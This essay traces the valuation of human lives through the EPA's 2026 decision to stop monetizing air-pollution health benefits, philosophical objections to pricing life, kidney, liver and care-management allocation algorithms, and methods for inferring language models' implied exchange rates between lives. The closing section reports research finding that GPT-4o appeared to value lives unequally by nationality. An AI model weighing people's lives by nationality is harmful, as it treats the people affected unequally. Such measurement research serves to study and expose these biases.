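In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the illness and death that fine particles and ozone cause, but it kept adding up the cost of protecting people from them. Some philosophers and lawyers had argued for decades that governments shouldn't price lives, but they wanted officials to protect people without asking whether it was worth the money.

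People who argue against pricing lives tend to mix three different claims: that lives and money can't be compared at all, that pricing lives changes how people treat them, and that people have a right not to be put in danger by others, whatever it costs to leave them alone.

### Comparing lives with money

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, not just in different amounts. They use a tool, respect a colleague and love a child. Money is a suitable measure for things that people merely use, because another of the same kind would do as well. Anderson doubts that wages can show what safety is worth. A miner who takes a dangerous job to feed his children is meeting an obligation to them, and his choice doesn't show that he would accept the same danger from a factory upwind for the same money.

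In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz offered a test for things that can't be ranked on one scale. Suppose an official must choose between a road programme that would avert ten deaths and a $100 million library, and can't say that either is better. Then the library's budget grows by $1 million. If the two options had been equal, the extra money would make the library better, but the official is probably as unsure as before. So neither option was better, and they weren't equal either.

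This is a good argument against a single exact price, but officials can still make many comparisons without one. The same official would easily choose the ten lives over a $1 million library. Suppose officials can't decide whether averting a death is worth the money when it costs between $3 million and $30 million. They can still approve a rule that averts deaths at $300,000 each and reject one that costs $300 million per death averted. They need judgment beyond arithmetic only for rules within that range, much as RAND's economists left generals to choose from the efficient frontier.

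### Whether a price lowers the value

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), Steven Kelman of Harvard's Kennedy School compared pricing a life to putting a thermometer in a liquid, which changes the liquid's temperature. He thought that things lose some of their worth when they go on sale, just as praise means little from someone who will praise anyone for a fee. He also argued that declaring something not for sale tells other people how highly to value it and saves everybody from reconsidering whether to sell it with each new offer.

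Some evidence supports this. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community. About half said yes. When the researchers added that residents would receive compensation, support fell to about a quarter.

But that case involved offering people money for their consent, which a VSL in a regulatory analysis does not do. When American agencies replaced lost earnings with the VSL in the 1980s, they valued each prevented death about ten times as highly as before, which made protective rules easier to defend. If pricing life changed how highly the agencies valued it, the change was an increase.

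Kelman also objected to taking the price from private behaviour. People who drive too fast may still want the government to be more careful with lives than they are themselves, just as people with racial prejudices may support laws against discrimination. This seems right, though it could equally be a reason to use a higher price rather than none.

The economist Trudy Cameron blames the term "value of a statistical life" for much of the hostility toward the concept. In "Euthanizing the Value of a Statistical Life" (2010), she proposed that economists instead speak of people's "willingness to swap" other goods for a one-in-a-million cut in their risk of dying, a measure much like a price per micromort. Her wording might have spared the EPA some of the anger over the senior discount, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks a company has no right to impose the risk.

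### A right not to be endangered

Nobody thinks that a person who would pay $10 million to see someone dead is entitled to shoot them because the official value of a life is lower. Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, asks why a factory should then be free to keep killing somebody with its fumes whenever stopping would cost more than that official value. Courts do assign a monetary value to deaths, but only afterwards, when money is the only remedy left.

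The usual answer is that the factory's victims are only statistical, but Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that this explains how people behave. When someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, nobody knew who would swallow the next one, and the public was terrified. Yet city dwellers walk past homeless people whose faces they can see. She suspects that people help those they identify *with*, which is a poor basis for deciding whom the law protects.

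She also complains that analysts price statistical people unequally. To value the lives that better mammograms would save, the Food and Drug Administration started from $5 million, a figure based mostly on the wages of male blue-collar workers aged about 30. It spread the sum over the 44.2 years such a man could expect to live, at a 7 percent discount rate, and got $368,000 a year. It then adjusted for disability and got $373,000 per QALY for women with breast cancer.

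Heinzerling also argues, less convincingly, that because economists insist they value only risks, they should add a separate amount for the deaths themselves. But people pay to reduce a risk of death because they don't want to die, so adding that amount would count much of the same loss twice.

Kelman's version of the rights argument begins with duties. He imagines an old man in Nazi Germany who is thinking of speaking out against Hitler. The man would lose his pension and change nothing, so speaking out would fail a cost-benefit test, yet few people would call it wrong. Kelman allows that duties and rights can give way when they conflict, but he argues that officials then have to deliberate about them and can't just add up costs and benefits.

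He also noticed that a cost-benefit test can't settle who holds the right to begin with, so somebody has to assign it before the calculation can start. Suppose a filter for a factory costs $100 per resident. If the residents have a right to clean air, they might demand $200 each to give it up, and the factory will install the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents might be able to pay only $20 each, and it won't. I think this is Kelman's strongest argument, because the gap between the two sums is so large in surveys, though in theory it should nearly vanish for very small risks.

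A strict right against imposed risk would forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers everybody else on the road. Sunstein has accepted that people may have a right not to face risks above a certain size, but doubts that it covers risks of around 1 in 100,000. Heinzerling could answer that a risk of that size, faced by each of ten million people, kills about a hundred of them. Both points seem correct, so the right needs a limit, and somebody has to choose it. The right also gives little guidance to a health service dividing its budget among patients, because nobody imposed their diseases on them.

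### Arguing over *Priceless*

Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman brought these objections together in *Priceless* (2004). They wanted officials to look at costs and benefits as a whole without converting everything to money, take precautions against uncertain dangers, and care about who gets hurt. They pointed out that Congress funds the armed forces without first pricing their benefits.

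They later asked, with Rachel Massey, how some famous decisions would have fared under cost-benefit analysis when they were made. In the early 1970s, when the EPA first moved to take lead out of petrol, nobody could reliably quantify the harm lead did to children. An agency that needed a favourable calculation would probably not have acted. By 1985 the EPA had much better data, and its analysis strongly favoured removing most of the remaining lead.

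Defenders of pricing can use the same story. It shows that a benefit nobody has measured tends to count for nothing, which is why Viscusi wants agencies to put a realistic value on the lives they save. Sunstein's *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes defenders' expectation that without such analysis, dogma, intuition or interest-group power would drive regulation. Kelman's article drew a record number of replies from readers of *Regulation*, the magazine that printed it. One reader, James DeLong, argued in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* that an official needn't be a utilitarian to want to know a choice's consequences. Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, even recommends the method to environmentalists.

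The defenders' other main argument is that inconsistent prices lead to avoidable deaths. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham (later head of the White House's regulatory reviews) studied 185 American measures that together cost about $21 billion a year and averted about 57,000 deaths. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would avert about 60,000 more. Heinzerling objected that the government had never adopted most of the environmental measures in the study, so relaxing environmental rules couldn't have freed much of the money. Her objection undermines the study's popular use as an argument for relaxing those rules, but not its finding that the money could have saved more people.

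Kelman objected to the idea of implied prices because regulators may never have thought of the number that economists infer from their decision, in which case it played no part in their reasoning. He is right about how they reasoned, but people still die when money goes to a worse programme, whether or not anybody had a number in mind. Calculating the number afterwards is a way to find the mistake.

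### The turbine rule

The EPA introduced its new policy in a rule on combustion turbines, which burn gas or other fuels to generate power for data centres and other users. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form ozone and fine particles in the air. The rule tightened emission limits for large new turbines that run most of the time and loosened them for some large, efficient models that run less than half the time.

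The EPA explained its decision in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026). It wrote that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It especially criticized the shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average value, since a ton emitted upwind of a city does more harm than one emitted in a desert. It also wanted to investigate whether to treat pollution differently in places that already meet the national air standards, where it considers the effects more uncertain. It would report emissions but no dollar benefits until it was confident in its modelling.

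These are the main entries in its accounts for 2025 to 2032, with dollar figures discounted at 3 percent and tons added up over the period:

| Effect | Amount | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the stricter limits | – | $19.4 million |
| Savings from the looser limits | – | $53.2–106.4 million |
| Nitrogen oxides removed by the stricter limits | about 1,750 tons | none given |
| Nitrogen oxides added by the looser limits | about 990–1,970 tons | none given |
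| Illness and death | described in words only | none given |

The EPA concluded that the rule would save $33.8 million to $87.0 million. It expected emissions in 2032 to be 15 to 296 tons lower than without the rule, but its yearly figures add up to a change over the whole period of between a cut of 765 tons and a rise of 220 tons. These ranges depend on how many of the efficient turbines companies build. The savings include fuel that the efficient turbines will save over 30 years, while the EPA counted the extra pollution only through 2032, where its table of emissions ends.

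The EPA's complaint about averages and its wish for better models are reasonable, but they don't justify its conclusion. Lisa Robinson points out that a range of, say, $500 million to $1 billion is far more useful to an official than no estimate, and that leaving the benefits out suggests they are zero. She expects the interim policy to last because the EPA has cut its staff and budget so deeply. Heinzerling made a related point in 2000, while attacking the economists. She argued that if the science is uncertain, analysts should account for that in the probabilities. An analyst who thinks a pollutant has a 50 percent chance of being harmless should still count half the expected deaths.

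The EPA also overstated how precise its old estimates had been. It had published a range of estimates for the tighter limit on fine particles that it adopted in 2024. Robinson cites 2,000 or more deaths averted in 2032 and benefits about 37 times the costs, while The Republic reports the upper figures of 4,500 deaths averted and as much as $77 of benefits for every dollar spent. Even the lower estimate of benefits would have to be about 37 times too high before the costs exceeded the benefits.

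*EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that the EPA's 2024 analysis estimated the health benefits of the turbine limits at $27 million to $92 million a year. The agency was then considering different limits, so these estimates don't apply directly to the final rule. Still, the lower estimate is more than twice $12.4 million, the largest annual saving the EPA claimed for the final rule.

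### What the omission did

The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in its advisory *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) that the critics misunderstood the law. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base the turbine limits on the best proven technology, taking its cost into account, so the limits didn't rest on a cost-benefit test. Presidents, not Congress, require the cost-benefit analysis, through orders that courts don't enforce. The EPA told ABC News, for *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026), that declining to monetize health effects doesn't mean ignoring them.

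But in the accounts, the stricter limits cost $19.4 million and bring no benefit with a dollar value, so anyone who went by the total would scrap them and keep the looser ones. Leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit test has the same effect as valuing it at zero, as happened with the aircrews' lives in RAND's bombing study. The stricter limits survived because the law didn't make them depend on the total.

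So the case is good evidence for Viscusi and Sunstein's warning, but it doesn't refute Kelman or Heinzerling, who would have got rid of the test along with the prices. Kelman was content for officials to weigh lives saved against dollars spent without converting one into the other. But the EPA didn't give officials an estimate of lives saved either. To estimate deaths from emissions, an analyst has to estimate how much pollution people will breathe and how it will affect their health, and the EPA stopped before doing either. People who think it obscene to price a death therefore have as much reason to object to the EPA's decision as economists do.

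### Later repeals

The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email saying that the new language would go into every proposal from the EPA's air office. In February the agency repealed the 2024 amendments to its limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. Those amendments had included a new standard for particles and ended the more lenient treatment of plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, according to the environmental law programme Harvard EELP (2026). Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the EPA listed heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer among the known effects of breathing particles, but stated that it "did not quantify or monetize" any of them.

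The EPA also made an argument in that case about side benefits. Equipment that catches mercury also catches fine particles, and the particles account for most of the measured benefit. The National Law Review traces how the EPA gave these side benefits little weight in 2020, relied on them in 2023 and 2024, and has now turned against them again. Whether a law about mercury permits the EPA to act for the sake of particles is a fair legal question, but preventing a fatal heart attack adds just as much to welfare if the filter was meant for mercury.

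In September the EPA repealed most of its carbon limits for fossil-fuel power plants (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*). Health and environmental groups sued on 17 September, arguing that the EPA couldn't lawfully drop the limits without replacing them and that it discounted the harm from higher emissions. The court had not ruled by 5 October (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Faces Health Group Lawsuit*).

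Others have made the estimates that the EPA no longer makes. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, puts the harm from dirtier air after the repeal of the car and power plant standards at about $780 billion, on top of the damage to the climate. But the EPA doesn't have to put outside figures next to its own estimates of what companies save.

### Limits instead of prices

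The national standard for fine particles shows how a government can protect people without pricing their lives. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review the science and set a limit that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider costs in setting the limit. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9.

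Officials compare a three-year average with the limit. If a monitor records yearly averages of 8.5, 9.2 and 9.9, the mean is 9.2, and the area fails. The state must then write a plan to reduce the pollution, and it can consider costs in deciding which sources to control and how. The limit is a constraint on everything else the state does, and designers of AI objectives use constraints too. It is the same in rich and poor areas and doesn't depend on the residents' ages.

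The Biden-era soot limit has held up well against the change of policy. In June 2026 a federal appeals court rejected challenges to it from Republican states and business groups, and denied the Trump administration's request to throw it out (Law360, *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*). A month later another court ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas meet the limit (Jones, 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*). The EPA's doubts about the dollar value of cleaner air don't affect the limit, because the law doesn't let the agency set it by weighing costs against benefits in dollars.

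The weak point is the choice of the limit. Researchers haven't found a level at which fine particles are harmless, so a limit of 9 still leaves some people to die of pollution, and a limit of 8 would leave fewer. "Adequate" therefore has to mean less than perfect safety. Whoever picks 9 over 8 has accepted some deaths for some reason, and has probably considered cost. Estimates of the deaths and costs at each level would at least let the public see what was at stake, even if the law kept those estimates out of the decision.

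A standard can also be too strict to use. In 1970 Congress told the EPA to limit hazardous pollutants, such as those that cause cancer, with an "ample margin of safety". For many of them, only a limit of zero seemed to qualify, which would have meant closing whole industries. The EPA set only eight such standards in the next 20 years, according to Arnold & Porter's lawyers. In 1990 Congress replaced this approach. It listed 189 pollutants by name and told the EPA to start from what the best-controlled plants in each industry already achieved. Regulators could then act without pricing a life or proving that any level was safe, though the limits depend on how clean the best plants are. Congress kept the safety margin for a second review, which addresses any danger that remains after plants meet those limits.

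## Algorithms that allocate care and organs, 2007 to the present

The law protected the EPA's turbine limits from a calculation that left out their benefits, but patients have no similar protection when a health service ranks them by a score and offers care or an organ to whoever ranks first. If the score leaves something out, some patients wait longer or die, and they may never learn why.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues distinguish the target, which is what the software predicts, from the construct, which is what its designers wanted to know. Software can do harm because its target differs from the construct, or because it predicts the right target badly. Harm that would disappear if the predictions were perfect comes from bad prediction, while harm that would remain comes from the choice of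 target, and more data about that target won't help.

### Kidneys in the United States

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how Americans argued for about ten years over who should get kidneys from dead donors. In the early 2000s, kidneys went mostly to the patients who had waited longest, with some extra points for a good tissue match. A 75-year-old might get a kidney that could have worked for decades, while a 25-year-old might have to rejoin the list after getting one that soon failed.

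In 2007 the kidney committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit body that ran the national transplant system, presented an alternative called life years from transplant (LYFT). In simplified form,

LYFT = years of life with the transplant − 0.8 × years of life on dialysis without it

The 0.8 is a health score for life on dialysis, so LYFT is a gain in QALYs. (The full version also applied the 0.8 to any years after the new kidney failed.) Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 years with a transplant and 15 without, and a 60-year-old would live 14 years with one and 7 without. The younger patient's LYFT is 35 − (0.8 × 15), or 23, and the older patient's is 14 − (0.8 × 7), or 8.4. A system that maximized total LYFT would give the kidney to the 30-year-old.

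Older patients would have lost out, and so would many people with diabetes, who tend to die sooner after a transplant. Robinson describes Clive Grawe, a patient with an inherited kidney disease who spoke at a public hearing in St. Louis in 2009. Grawe had looked after himself and kept his kidneys working into middle age. Under the proposal, he would have had a better chance of a transplant if his kidneys had failed when he was younger.

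LYFT's survival models correctly predicted which of two patients would live longer only about two-thirds of the time. Grawe objected to the goal itself, so even perfect predictions wouldn't have answered him. LYFT came close to measuring what its designers wanted to maximize, so whether it was the wrong metric depends on the same moral question about age that divided people over the senior discount.

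In 2011 the committee instead proposed matching the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, and giving the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials objected that this age matching would break the law against age discrimination, and the committee dropped it.

The rules that took effect in December 2014 kept only the first part. The fifth of adult patients with the longest estimated survival get priority for the best fifth of kidneys. The estimate uses only age, diabetes, previous transplants and time on dialysis. For a 25-year-old who has been on dialysis for a year, diabetes lowers the estimate about as much as being 25 years older would. The rules still allocate most other kidneys largely by waiting time, with extra priority for patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' organs.

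The committee's simulations predicted about 8,400 more life-years from each year's transplants than under the old rules, though maximizing LYFT would have produced more. The committee also started counting waiting time from the first day of dialysis. This helped Black patients, who had often joined the list long after starting dialysis, and the gap in transplant rates between Black and White patients on the list narrowed.

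Patients like Grawe could object in time because the committee had published its formula and simulations before adopting anything. But the openness also had a drawback, because a far worse system stayed in place during the decade of argument, as Narayanan and colleagues point out.

### Predicting cost to find illness

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and help with appointments. The goal is to find the patients who need this help most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used product that instead predicted how much each patient would cost the following year.

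The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be put forward.

The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had more emergency visits and dialysis, but less surgery and specialist care. Poor access to doctors lowers patients' costs without improving their health. Even perfect predictions of cost would have left the problem in place, because cost was the wrong metric.

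Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the damage. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with the sickest Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill near the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

People often quote the 46.5 percent as the result of fixing the software, but the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no software knows in advance. To see what a real fix could do, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted:

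| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3 percent |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients without any new patient data. The count of conditions is still a proxy because it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people who seldom see a doctor.

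The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured people and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to build a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. At equal scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84 percent. This result came from stored data, so it doesn't show whom hospitals have enrolled since.

Reporters identified the product as Impact Pro, from the health company Optum. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the product didn't discriminate or stop using it. Optum correctly answered that the model was good at predicting cost, as it was designed to do, but the problem was that it had been designed to predict cost.

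In 2024 HHS issued a rule that forbids health providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support care decisions. From May 2025, these organizations also had to make reasonable efforts to find any such tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The ban covers software like Impact Pro, but the required search would not have found it, because race wasn't among its inputs. Narayanan and colleagues think that people who look for bias focus too much on a model's inputs and too little on what it predicts.

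### The British liver score

The UK's system for allocating livers had a better goal than predicting cost. In November 2013, a working group began looking for the method that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The British Liver Trust, a charity, says the health service considered three goals: giving livers to the sickest patients (need), to those who would live longest afterwards (utility), or to those who would gain the most extra life from the operation (benefit).

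Benefit combines the other two, and estimating it takes two statistical models. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant, and the other predicts how long the patient would survive with the liver on offer. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the designers tested the models on patients whose records were not used to build them. The designers simulated allocating livers by each model alone and by the difference between their predictions, and the difference did best.

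The health service adopted this Transplant Benefit Score on 20 March 2018. It replaced a system in which livers went to hospitals by region and doctors there chose recipients mainly by need. The score uses 28 variables, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the ranking of patients changes with every liver.

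The score stops counting after five years. For each of the next 1,826 days, the models estimate the chance that the patient will be alive with the transplant, *A*ₜ, and without it, *B*ₜ. The score adds up the differences:

score = Σ (*A*ₜ − *B*ₜ), for *t* = 1 to 1,826

The result is the number of extra days of life the patient can expect within five years. If a liver would keep someone alive for 40 years, the last 35 don't count.

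### How five years hides thirty

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a 62-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. (The figures are invented and, for simplicity, treat lifespans as certain.) The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one 14. With a five-year limit, both count as living 5 years after the operation, so the younger patient gains 2 years (5 − 3), the older patient gains 4 (5 − 1), and the liver goes to the older patient.

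A slightly longer horizon wouldn't change that:

| Years counted | Gain at 30 | Gain at 62 | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 62-year-old |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 62-year-old |
| 15 | 12 | 14 | 62-year-old |
| 20 | 17 | 14 | 30-year-old |
| No limit | 32 | 14 | 30-year-old |

If two patients would both outlive the horizon with a new liver, the score credits them with the same number of years after the transplant. It then ranks them only by need, meaning how soon each would die without one.

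Narayanan and colleagues find that this is roughly what happened. About 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups and hardly affects the ranking. Taking survival after the operation into account had been the main argument for replacing the older, simpler measure of need.

PSC Support, a patient group, saw the fault three years before the scheme began. It represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults. Walmsley (2015) gave the group's response to the plan that March, in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*. She agreed that benefit was the best goal in principle, but wrote that stopping at five years "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". She also pointed out that a long wait does particular harm to people who are starting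 careers and families.

The designers chose five years because their data went no further. There are now more records of people who have lived for decades after a transplant, but the score also depends on how long people would live without one, which is much harder to estimate. When the health service tried to update its models, NHS Blood and Transplant (2021) found too few deaths on the waiting list after two years to make reliable estimates, because by then nearly everyone had received a liver, died or left the list. A lifetime horizon would require assumptions about the missing years, but that doesn't justify leaving them out. A rough guess that a 30-year-old will get 30 years from a new liver is much closer to the truth than an estimate of five years.

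The five-year limit is a wrong metric by the test of perfect prediction. Even if the models predicted every patient's next five years perfectly, they would still rank the 62-year-old higher. The designers' goal of gaining as many life-years as possible was reasonable, but they maximized only the life-years gained within five years.

### Sarah Meredith and the calculator

The public learned about the problem in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she found out by accident that an algorithm would decide her place. Her liver doctors knew little about it and couldn't override the score, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service how it worked, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

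She then found an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built to reproduce the score. Anyone could enter a patient's details and see how changing the age affected the score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

Attia and colleagues tested this in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. They took blood results and ages from 1,808 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, filled in the other variables with representative made-up values, and calculated the scores. The middle patient in each age group looked like this:

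| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The rows don't subtract exactly because each is a separate median.)

The two groups were equally ill by the UKELD score, the earlier British measure based on blood tests, and by two measures that other countries use. Yet the older patients' benefit scores were nearly twice as high. Some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a score above 60. The allocation systems in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries, such as Germany and the Netherlands, did not favour older patients in this way.

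Almost all of the difference comes from the predictions of survival without a transplant. Older people probably die sooner at the same level of liver disease, but it isn't clear that they die three times as fast. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted these predictions. If so, the score had a measurement error as well as the wrong metric, and both disadvantaged younger patients.

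The study modelled scores and did not count deaths. Young patients could also get a transplant outside the score, which covers only livers from donors whose brains have died. Hospitals still choose who gets livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, and these have made up about a quarter of transplants from dead donors since 2018. Some doctors have given them to patients who were passed over under the score, but these livers are about twice as likely to fail.

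### Cancer as an advantage

The score had a different flaw for patients with liver cancer. Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", and nothing else, raised their predicted survival without a transplant. This lowered the calculated benefit of a transplant, so patients with cancer ranked lower on the list. They rarely got a liver through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic.

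The designers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different records. The patients in the cancer records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, specialists replied in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers. That could explain why cancer patients as a group live longer on the list, but it can't explain why adding cancer to a particular patient's record should lengthen her predicted survival.

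Narayanan and colleagues compare the liver error with one in an earlier model, which rated pneumonia patients as safer if they also had asthma. Asthmatic patients did fare better in the data, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers caught that error before any hospital used the model. The liver error was harder to see because each of the two models looked sensible on its own, and the problem appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

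Better predictions would have removed this harm, so within the five years that the score counts, the cancer error is a case of the right metric measured badly. It was also easier to correct. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records that the scheme's monitoring committee noticed how few offers cancer patients were getting. In October 2022 the health service updated the estimates in all the models. In May 2023 it removed the effect of one more variable, whether the patient was in hospital, but neither change altered the five-year limit.

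### Whether fewer people died waiting

The scheme's defenders have good evidence that it did part of what they wanted. Allen and colleagues compared its first two years with the period before and found that deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly. Patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after the operation did not get worse. Attia and colleagues also report that death rates on the list became about equal across ages. This suggests that older patients had been dying more often under the old system. If so, moving livers towards them corrected an existing unfairness.

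The improvement is harder to see over a longer period. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), 10 to 11 percent of patients in the years before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, the share has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, so at least one group of patients under it did slightly worse than those before. The pandemic and the supply of livers also affect these figures, and the share of patients who got a transplant within a year has varied from 59 to 74 percent.

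The gains also may not come from measuring benefit. The health service switched from regional to national offers on the same day it introduced the score, which let livers reach very sick patients in regions that had been short of them. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change and a better estimate of need explain the fall in deaths. A simpler national score based on need might have worked as well, though nobody has tested that on real patients.

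If the score mainly measures need, deaths on the list are also the outcome that should improve most. They don't show whether the scheme achieved its other aim, which NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes as more life-years from each transplanted liver. To check that, researchers would have to count the years patients live beyond the fifth.

### The review and what replaces the score

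The health service began a formal review of the scheme, and in April 2025 seven patient groups sent a joint response, which PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) reproduces. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but they asked the service to reconsider the five-year limit and the weight on age, and to include patients' quality of life while they wait in the score. One patient waited two years with an itch so constant that she could hardly sleep or work. A score that counts only survival gives no weight to such symptoms. Here a low quality of life would strengthen a patient's claim, because a transplant would also treat its cause.

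The review's draft report proposed giving up on benefit. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement of 29 September 2025, sets out its main recommendations:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to the UKELD score;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- an appeals process, which PSC Support wants immediately;
- a public tool for calculating a patient's priority;
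- one system for cancer and rarer conditions, with standard extra points for diagnoses that the main score treats badly.

A score based on need would stop a 30-year-old from falling behind an equally sick 62-year-old. This is a more modest aim than giving her credit for the decades ahead of her, which the present score doesn't do either, but it is one that doctors can measure. Narayanan and colleagues had suggested keeping the predictions and adding a constraint so that the ages of liver recipients roughly match what society thinks fair, which would require somebody to specify the right mix of ages.

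The review also found that the health service had left some agreed changes to the scheme undone for more than five years. By November 2025 its statisticians were estimating the effects of the recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). A month later Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Mumford heads the statistics team for organ donation and transplants, and Rowe co-wrote the 2024 study that found the bias against younger patients.

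The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still uses the Transplant Benefit Score. PSC Support wants hospitals to keep control of the livers they now allocate themselves until a new score is proven not to disadvantage another group.

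## How language models value lives, 2025 and 2026

The British liver score has a published formula, so outsiders could build a calculator and show patients how much their age lowered their score. Nobody has written a formula for how a language model should weigh one life against another, so researchers have to infer one from its answers, as Jack Carlson inferred the Air Force's price for a pilot from the safety equipment it bought.

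In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how language models value lives by having them repeatedly choose between pairs of outcomes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Later work suggests that this ratio depends heavily on how the question is worded.

### From choices to an exchange rate

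Each prompt describes two outcomes, such as some number of people from one country being saved from terminal illness and some number from another. The model must choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, which gave them a probability for each choice.

They turned these probabilities into utilities with a random-utility model. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with a spread σ, and that the language model picks whichever outcome happens to be higher at that moment. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

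P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the square root is 1 and *x* has a mean 0.8 higher than *y*, the model picks *x* 79 percent of the time. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best fit all the recorded choices.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a curve for each group of people, with *N* as the number of lives:

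U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves reach the same utility. As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.5 for both country X and country Y, while *b* is 0.8 for X and 0 for Y. Saving one person in X has a utility of 0.8. The curve for Y reaches 0.8 when ln(*N*) is 1.6, or *N* is about 5, so one life in X is worth about five in Y.

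The slope *a* measures how strongly the choices respond to the number of people saved, and it has a large effect on the result:

| Slope of both curves | How often the model picks one life in X over one in Y | Lives in Y that equal one life in X |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 79% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 79% | 24.5 |

The preference between single lives is the same in every row. A model whose answers depend little on the number of lives can therefore have an enormous exchange rate even if it only mildly prefers one country. People have a similar weakness. In the Ontario survey, the amounts they offered to pay rose far less than the cut in risk did.

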